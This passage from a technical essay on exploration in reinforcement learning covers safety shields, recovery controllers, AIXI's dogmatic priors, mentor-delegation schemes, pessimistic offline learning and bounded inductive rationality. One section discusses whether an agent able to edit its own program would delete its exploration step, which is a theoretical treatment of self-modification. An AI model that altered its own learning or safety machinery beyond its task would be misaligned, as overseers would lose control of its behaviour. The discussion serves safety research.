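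A constraint works through the reward. The designer sets a cost for each unsafe event and a limit on the expected total. In the common Lagrangian method, the learner maximises reward minus λ times cost, and λ rises while the cost is above the limit, so the penalty grows only after the learner has exceeded the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object that such methods cannot guarantee safety at any particular time. Their shield can guarantee it with high confidence, but it requires data about the dangers that someone or something must already have collected.

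### How much safety and reward the safeguards trade

Brorholt and colleagues tested their shield on five simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each configuration. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward. Without a shield, the final policy earned a reward of 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1 per cent of episodes. With a shield that had a long enough lookahead, it earned 5.12 and had no accidents. Shields with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the risky road, because the danger there came late.

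In another task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The unshielded policy earned 30.35 but had an accident in 99.2 per cent of episodes, while the shielded one earned 8.27 with accidents in 3.9 per cent. With a shield given the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 with accidents in 4.5 per cent. So roughly half of the lost reward was due to avoiding accidents, and the rest was due to the first shield lacking the true probabilities.

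*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a recovery controller that takes over when a walking robot leaves a safe region around its upright posture and hands back control once the robot is steady. The paper compares this approach with PPO, a popular learning algorithm without safeguards, and with two constrained methods. The table gives average results from ten simulated training runs on two four-legged robots.

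| Method | Falls in training, Ant | Final reward, Ant | Falls in training, Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safeguard | 37,600 | 259 | 17,458 |
| CPO, constrained | 838 | 1,153 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, constrained | 3,586 | 1,530 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer, with recovery | 866 | 2,698 | 830 |

Even the safest methods led to more than 800 falls. The constrained methods had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, but CPO ended up at 0.96 on Go1, about 19 times the limit. Training the recovery controller also caused falls. If all of them are counted in a single run, SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO on the Ant shrinks from 43-fold to twofold. A poor recovery controller can be worse than none. On another simulated robot, some led to about three times as many falls as PPO.

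When a mistake is irreversible, a method should be judged on its whole training run, because final scores can leave out earlier violations. In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues ran seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The most cautious, PPO-Lagrangian, met the cost limit in 96 per cent of cases but earned little reward. P3O most often had the best reward among the safe policies, but met the limit in only 71 per cent of cases. The researchers also tracked four methods throughout training on the easiest level. When a simulated humanoid had to walk without breaking a speed limit, all four methods ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training.

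Safety constraints reduce the reward in some tasks but not in others. In *MC-CPO* (2026), a simulated tutoring system received a reward of 0.999 when it was free to break its teaching constraints, which it did in nearly every episode, and 0.600 when it had to respect them. But the robots in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had almost no violations and finished with results similar to those of an unconstrained learner. That paper also found that the best policy is safe in some tasks and unsafe in others. This explains much of the difference, because a constraint has little effect on the reward when it already allows the behaviour with the highest reward.

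*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) counts each excess over the limit in full, so safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. By that measure, its method had far fewer violations than two other methods on a simulated quadrotor. It also ended with the lowest regret, 57 compared with 88 and 94, although the other methods had done better early on, while they were exceeding the limit.

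### A blocked action goes untested again

A safeguard that stops an agent from taking an action also stops it from learning about that action. Brorholt and colleagues encountered this problem. Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. The agent then collects no more data about it, so the range stays wide and the shield goes on blocking it. If the true risk is 12 per cent, the judgment that the action is too risky is a spurious counterfactual, and the shield plays the same role as the rich trader in the market.

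Leaving a blocked action untested does harm only if the action isn't actually fatal. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) similarly warns that a shielded agent may become too conservative if it never sees some parts of its environment.

False alarms can make an agent less safe. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often, so the estimates of that route's risk became precise. The risk estimates for other routes had wide ranges, which made those routes look worse. The shield kept the agent on the familiar route, although a safer one may have existed.

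Brorholt and colleagues solved the problem by letting random actions bypass the shield. With probability ε, set at 0.05, the agent picks at random from all its actions, and otherwise it follows the shield. In two of the five tasks, it found better routes than a fully shielded agent did. Random actions can also lead it into traps again, which is tolerable in a simulator that restarts after each accident. A shield can instead assume the best case, 10 per cent in the example, and allow the action until experience shows that it is too dangerous. The UCB algorithm is optimistic in the same way, and this approach works only if the agent survives finding out that it was wrong.

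A shield that learns what to block has the same difficulty at the start. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its list of forbidden actions alongside the agent. Violations were more common early on, before the list was accurate, and later fell to almost zero.

Recovery controllers allow the risky action but change what follows it. When a robot leans too far, the controller steadies it, so the robot learns only what leaning leads to with the controller on. What it learned may be wrong once the controller is off. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched off the controller after training, the Ant still walked well, but Go1 received less reward than before. They therefore treat the controller as a permanent part of the robot.

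### Agents that nobody can predict

Random exploration makes an agent harder to verify, even when it causes no accident. An inspector can run a deterministic program once in a given situation and know what it will always do there. But an agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of passing a thousand tests without taking it. To be 95 per cent confident that the probability is below one in a million, the inspector would need about three million tests without a fatal action.

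Reading the program is faster, because ε is written in it. But the inspector can no longer conclude that the agent will never take the action, only that it rarely will. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a guarantee of this kind, that the probability of staying safe is above a threshold. The guarantee itself holds only with a certain confidence, because it rests on sampled data.

Part of this problem is avoidable. The agent must not be able to predict its own exploratory actions, but an inspector can work out every one in advance if the agent takes its random numbers from a generator whose seed only the inspector knows. A log of these actions would also help after an accident, because an observer otherwise can't tell a random action from one the agent chose deliberately. An agent that explores whenever a market price falls too low is harder to check, because the inspector would have to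 rerun the whole market.

Unpredictability also makes other agents worse off, because they must prepare for actions that usually don't happen. Suppose a driver can save 10 seconds at a junction by trusting an automated car to give way, but a crash would be as bad for her as losing 100,000 seconds. Trusting the car is worthwhile only if it fails to give way less than once in 10,000 times. If the car explores by driving on once in 1,000 times, she should wait. She then loses 10 seconds at every junction, including the 999 in 1,000 where the car would have given way.

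Other agents can make an otherwise harmless experiment irreversible. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might each cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. If each of them also defects at random on one round in a hundred, the first defection comes after about 50 rounds on average. From then on, both players earn about 1 a round instead of 2. The other player's rule, rather than the payoffs, makes that single defection irreversible. A more forgiving rule would limit the damage, but it would also give a deliberate defector more opportunity to exploit it.

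### Would an agent delete its own exploration step?

An agent that understood these risks and could edit its own program might remove the exploration step, and *Musings on Exploration* predicts that it would. By the agent's own estimates, the step picks either the action it would have taken anyway or one that is no better. If a test is worth making for the information it brings, an agent that plans ahead has already included the value of that information in its estimates and makes the test on purpose. The post gives the example of AIXI, whose policy, by AIXI's own beliefs at any time, has a higher expected value than the same policy with random exploration added.

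Suppose the agent with ten actions expects to earn 1 on each of its next 1,000 steps, and correctly believes that one action would destroy it. If it keeps exploring at random with ε = 0.01, its expected earnings fall from 1,000 to about 632.

The weakness of this argument is that the agent judges the step by the same beliefs the step is meant to correct. An agent that wrongly thinks the 10-dollar bill is worthless would delete the step and always take the 5. The post concedes that AIXI can get stuck this way. If it starts out nearly convinced that any departure from a certain sequence of actions leads to hell, it never departs from that sequence.

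Demski replied in the comments that an agent would keep the step if it could see that the step was useful. His clearest case is the chicken rule, because an agent could see that it would lose the ability to reason about alternatives if it deleted the rule.

He compares the choice to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent that sees a million dollars in one box could take both boxes and gain another 1,000 dollars. But the predictor puts the million there only if it expects the agent to take only that box. Similarly, an agent that found a proof that it won't take some action might then prefer to ignore the chicken rule. Its commitment to follow the rule prevents such a proof from existing, which lets the agent reason properly in the situations that do arise.

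Demski thinks the same considerations seem to apply to exploration, though he adds that a better understanding might distinguish it from the chicken rule. The two already differ in risk, because a sound agent never has to act on the chicken rule, while exploration corrects false beliefs only when the agent takes an exploratory step that could do harm. To keep exploring, the agent would have to believe that its estimates are wrong in ways they don't reflect, and that finding out justifies the risk. Demski's reply is therefore convincing for the chicken rule but much less so for exploration in a world with traps.

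Instead of deleting the step, the agent could also edit it to exempt the actions it believes to be fatal. This exemption would act as a shield and produce the same false alarms.

An agent that wanted to keep its exploration step might still delete it by accident. If "delete the exploration step" is one of the ten actions it tries at random, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 time steps. A designer who wants the exploration step to last has to exempt at least that action from random choice.

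## Can an agent get sound counterfactuals without acting at random?

An agent without an exploration step still needs expectations for the actions it rejects. Some theories supply them mainly by definition. Lexicographic probabilities rank events that the agent considers impossible, modal UDT derives an action's consequences from the source code of the agent's world, and Demski's 2021 proposal treats counterfactuals as quantities in their own right. But most agents don't have their world's source code, and a definition doesn't tell them what an untried action does. They have to learn that from deliberate experiments, someone who already knows, old records or a causal model.

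### Experiments that pay for themselves

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and follows the plan with the highest expected total reward. It runs an experiment only if the reward it expects to gain from acting on the result, called the value of information, is greater than the reward it expects to give up by experimenting.

Suppose an agent will choose between the two bills N times. It knows that the 5 brings 5 dollars, but it thinks that the 10 brings 10 dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise. If it tries the 10 once and then keeps to the better bill, it expects

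p × 10N + (1 − p) × 5(N − 1),

compared with 5N for always taking the 5. The experiment is worthwhile if p is greater than 1/(N + 1). With one choice left, p must be above one half, but with 99 choices left it need only be above 1 per cent. Now add a probability h that the 10 is a trap that leaves the agent with nothing for ever. With 99 choices left, p must be greater than (1 + 98h)/100, so a 10 per cent chance of a trap raises the threshold from 1 per cent to 10.8 per cent.

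AIXI does the same with a prior that gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. AIXI can therefore predict what would follow from any action, however unlikely it is to take that action. It never divides by the probability of its own action, so 0/0 cannot arise.

AIXI's expectations about an untried action still depend on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of what it does, but generally not of what it avoids doing.

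### A prior that threatens hell

Leike and Hutter show how much damage a bad prior can do. Let π be any computable policy, such as "always take the 5", and let ξ be an ordinary prior over environments. They construct an environment ν that matches ξ exactly while the agent follows π, but sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is zero forever, once it deviates. Their "dogmatic prior" gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it meets the formal requirements for AIXI.

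ν and ξ make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so nothing the agent sees changes their relative weights. The probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and the probability of ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε). Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent's future rewards average between 0 and 1. Deviating earns nothing under ν and an average of at most 1 under ξ, so the agent expects at most 0.0099 from deviating. If following π gives an average of 0.02, the agent keeps following π, even if ξ predicts perfect rewards forever after a deviation.

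Like the rich trader's false prices, the threat of hell lasts because the agent never takes the action that would test it. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can stay forever on any bandit arm with a positive average payoff. In a task that rewards it for predicting bits, it can follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this in the prediction task, since no later punishment can deter it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a more general version of the theorem by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviation.

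AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Leike and Hutter call the languages behind their examples unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural programming language. One possible criterion is that the language can run ordinary programs with little extra code, but the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits for ε = 0.01.

*Musings on Exploration* predicts that real agents will find evidence against most imaginary traps without taking the feared action. For example, small nuclear tests in uninhabited areas show what a full arsenal would do. A world with an extra law of physics that applies only after one action also has a longer description, so it gets less weight. A commenter replied that a prior over all programs includes simple hypotheses that predict well until a critical decision and then turn manipulative. The argument from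 simplicity is a good reason to choose a prior that favours simple worlds, but it doesn't help an agent that already has a dogmatic prior.

Extra exploration would eventually correct the prior. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, which adds exploration to a Bayesian agent, but it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. A Bayesian agent doesn't need added exploration in worlds where it can always get back to every state, and so can't be trapped, provided it looks further and further ahead.

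### Asking before taking a risk

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with two possible worlds. In one, action a brings a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a trap, a permanent state with no reward. In the other, the actions are swapped. No algorithm can do well in both worlds, because an agent that knows nothing else can tell them apart only by risking the trap.

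Kosoy's agent can therefore delegate any step to an advisor. The advisor's action affects the world exactly as the agent's own action would, and the agent sees what the advisor did and what followed. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value. In every state, the advisor must also take an optimal action with a probability greater than some ε. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor's behaviour, and one of them is true. It divides time into intervals and proceeds as follows:

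1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the policy that is best under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

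Let H be the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Kosoy proves that the agent's total loss compared with the optimal policy grows no faster than H^(3/4), and that the number of delegations is very likely on the order of H^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million steps, these figures are a million and a hundred, each multiplied by a constant. The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent delegates therefore both go to zero as the horizon grows. The constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

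This scheme still involves exploration. The advisor now takes the optimal action with probability ε, and the agent still draws its hypotheses at random. But both choose only among safe actions, and the agent can do better than an advisor who acts almost at random. The guarantee fails if the advisor occasionally makes a fatal mistake, or if others respond differently to the advisor than to the agent, as an employer might if the security guard's supervisor took the money instead of the guard.

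*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that needs no list of possible worlds. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who may be imperfect. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it in every round. The agent never observes these probabilities. It relies on an assumption called local generalization, which says that if the agent in situation x does what the mentor would do in x′ instead of what the mentor would do in x, its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round falls by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

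This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, which averages 0.000025 and falls to zero at the section's edges. The mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent guess the safe action in the next, so an agent that has asked in only a few sections guesses wrong about half the time. Over a million rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, while the mentor always avoids it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove in general that if an agent's share of rounds spent asking goes to zero, in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

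The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary prediction problems. The agent then predicts what the mentor would do, and asks the mentor for help when the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. If n numbers describe a situation, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe over T rounds shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)) as T grows, and the share of rounds in which it asks also goes to zero.

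*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that collect rewards in a world where actions have lasting effects. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts separately, so if the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, every later step adds to its loss. Over T steps, both the agent's total loss and the number of questions it asks grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10, so in a complicated world the agent may have to ask on most steps. It must also recognise unfamiliar situations reliably, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge is a major open problem.

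These agents learn what the mentor would do but don't learn what other actions would lead to. If the mentor always takes the 5, the agent learns to take the 5, and its loss relative to the mentor is zero. Kosoy's agent could discover that the 10 is better, provided the advisor sometimes takes it. An agent that imitates a mentor doesn't need counterfactuals, because it relies on someone who has presumably already judged the alternatives.

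### Pessimism about thin records

Sometimes a learner has only a fixed record of past choices, such as a hospital's treatment history. Ordinary Q-learning does badly on such a record because it looks for the action with the highest estimated value. If many actions are rare in the record, that action is probably one the learner overrates by chance. A learner that could act would try the action and discover the mistake, but a learner limited to the record cannot.

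A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, whereas UCB adds a bonus. Suppose three treatments have true average results between 0 and 1, and the penalty for a treatment that appears n times is 1/√n.

| Treatment | Times in the record | Average result | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| B | 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | none | 0 (lowest possible) |

The learner chooses A. If the penalties are large enough to cover the errors in the estimates, A's true value is at least 0.55, and it falls below the best treatment's by at most twice the best treatment's penalty. That bound is 0.1 if A is best. If B is best, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, and if C is best, there is no bound. In 2021, Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved a similar result for sequences of decisions. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced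 in 2020, applies the idea to neural networks by lowering the estimates of actions that the record doesn't support.

Pessimism limits the harm from bad estimates, but it adds no information. Treatment C may be the best of the three, but if the hospital follows the learner's advice and adds the results to the record, A's average becomes more precise while C remains untried, so the learner never finds out. A cautious shield can likewise keep blocking a harmless action. The method is also limited by the record, so someone else must already have tried the good actions and survived the bad ones.

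### Cutting an action loose from its causes

A causal model has an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes. In Judea Pearl's theory, one evaluates an action through an intervention: delete the equation for the action, set the action by hand, and recompute everything that depends on it. The five-and-ten problem needs two equations:

action = what the agent's program returns

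money = the value of the bill that the action picks up

The program returns "the 10". To evaluate taking the 5 instead, we replace the first equation with "action = the 5", and the second equation then gives 5 dollars. As in Lewis's causal decision theory, it doesn't matter that this action has zero probability.

Someone still has to supply the second equation. An agent that has only taken the 10 could fit its experience equally well with an equation in which taking the 5 brings nothing. It needs evidence from elsewhere, such as what happened when other people took a 5-dollar bill. The agent can use a causal model to apply such evidence to a different setting, but not to find out what happens in a kind of situation nobody has observed.

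The modeller also has to decide where to cut. This is easy for a robot arm that receives signals from a separate computer, because the signal is the action and everything after it belongs to the world. It is much harder when other things in the world depend on the same program. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program. If the modeller cuts at the agent's hand, the prediction stays fixed, and taking both boxes brings 1,000 dollars more. If the modeller cuts at the program's output, which determines both the hand's movement and the prediction, taking one box brings a million dollars and taking both brings 1,000. The physical events are the same in both models, so which choice earns more depends on where the modeller cuts.

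A further difficulty with cutting at the output is that a program's output is a mathematical fact, and the modeller has to specify which other facts would change with it. Suppose the predictor runs a program that does the same calculations as the agent's in a different order, or one that agrees with the agent's program 99 per cent of the time. The modeller must decide whether the predictor's output would also change before using the intervention to get an answer. Eisenstat found the same difficulty in the Troll Bridge problem.

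AIXI is designed so that its actions enter each environment from outside. This gives it an expectation for every action, but also prevents it from representing a world that contains AIXI itself.

### Testing whoever promises most

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, leave the rewards of untaken actions undefined. Each day, their agent faces a set of options, chooses one and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also consults a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" has to satisfy two conditions in the long run:

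- On average, its estimates do not exceed its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must test it by following its recommendation. On those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. An agent that always takes the 5 and estimates 0.5 violates the second condition, because some hypothesis promises 1 each day for taking the 10. Whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, it gets exactly 1, so the shortfall stays at zero. The agent must therefore stop rejecting the hypothesis and raise its estimate to 1. The first condition then requires it to earn 1 on average, so it takes the 10 nearly every day.

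Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity. A hypothesis gains or loses money in the auction only when the agent follows its recommendation, so it cannot bet that the 10 is worthless. The rich trader could make that bet at no cost in Garrabrant's market, but in the auction it could keep the agent away from the 10 only by bidding more for the 5 than the 5 is worth, and it would run out of money.

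The guarantee does little to limit how long this takes. In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis in place i gets an allowance of 1/(n × i²) on day n. If another hypothesis regularly bids 0.5 for the 5, the second hypothesis on the list can outbid it after 4 days, but the tenth needs about 3 × 10²¹ days. A designer could use a larger allowance, but the agent would then test more bad advice.

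The agent still has to explore, though it doesn't choose at random when to test. Suppose the second hypothesis on the list promises 1 for an option that brings nothing. It can win the auction at most seven times in the first million days, because it loses more than 0.5 with each win. But it keeps receiving its allowance, so it will eventually win again. The tests are rare and limited to options that some hypothesis recommends, but they never stop. Like the theory of exploring logical inductors, this theory cannot represent an option that is fatal to test.

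Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring randomness because they think a theory of rational choice should not depend on having a secret source of it. They describe an offer in which one option always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second. A deterministic agent does best to take the 0.5, but the other option would then have paid 1, so the agent's regret stays at 0.5 a day. An agent that could randomise in secret could instead bring its average regret to zero.

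Reducing regret can also be the wrong aim. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses the first option with probability p. That option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. With p = 1, the agent earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second option would have paid 1. With p = 0, it earns only 0.25 but has no regret. An agent that minimises regret therefore picks the worse policy. Agents that learned from random exploration did the same when they took both boxes.

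In Newcomb's problem, a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take one box if doing so reliably brings the million. As with random exploration, this holds only if the predictor foresees the agent's tests.

Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but this depends on when they test defection. In the proof, each agent tests it only on rounds when the other defects too. With the payoffs from the first section, defecting then brings 1, so a hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff from defection than from mutual cooperation soon looks unreliable. If an agent tested defection while the other cooperated, it would get 3 and the hypothesis would look reliable. The two conditions allow either schedule. Game theorists had the same choice when they decided whether players tremble together or separately.

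### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues start from AIXI but remove the boundary between the agent and its environment. Their embedded Bayesian agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so one agent's action can be evidence about what others will do. If two AI systems come from the same base model, one system's decision to cooperate suggests that the other will too. A preference for simple universes supports this inference, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

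Removing the boundary brings back the difficulty that AIXI avoided. The agents again need every action to have a probability above zero, and the grain of uncertainty described in the first section provides this. The agents do not have to carry out the unlikely action, so this is a tremble and not an exploration step.

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that if such an agent's prior gives the true universe positive weight, known as a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the truth along the histories that its actual policy produces. This condition is hard to meet when several agents learn about one another. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies that the other might follow, and the second player's best reply is missing from the first player's list. Adding it changes the first player's beliefs and may change her best reply, which may then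 be missing from the second player's list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues end this regress with a prediction method that can be applied to universes containing agents that use the same method.

The convergence still covers only what happens, not what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs. They need further conditions to prove that the agents approach an equilibrium based on the true similarities between them. Without those conditions, twins in the prisoner's dilemma might both defect because each believes that the other would defect even if it cooperated. Each would get 1 per round instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated, and since neither ever cooperates, nothing they see would contradict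 that belief.
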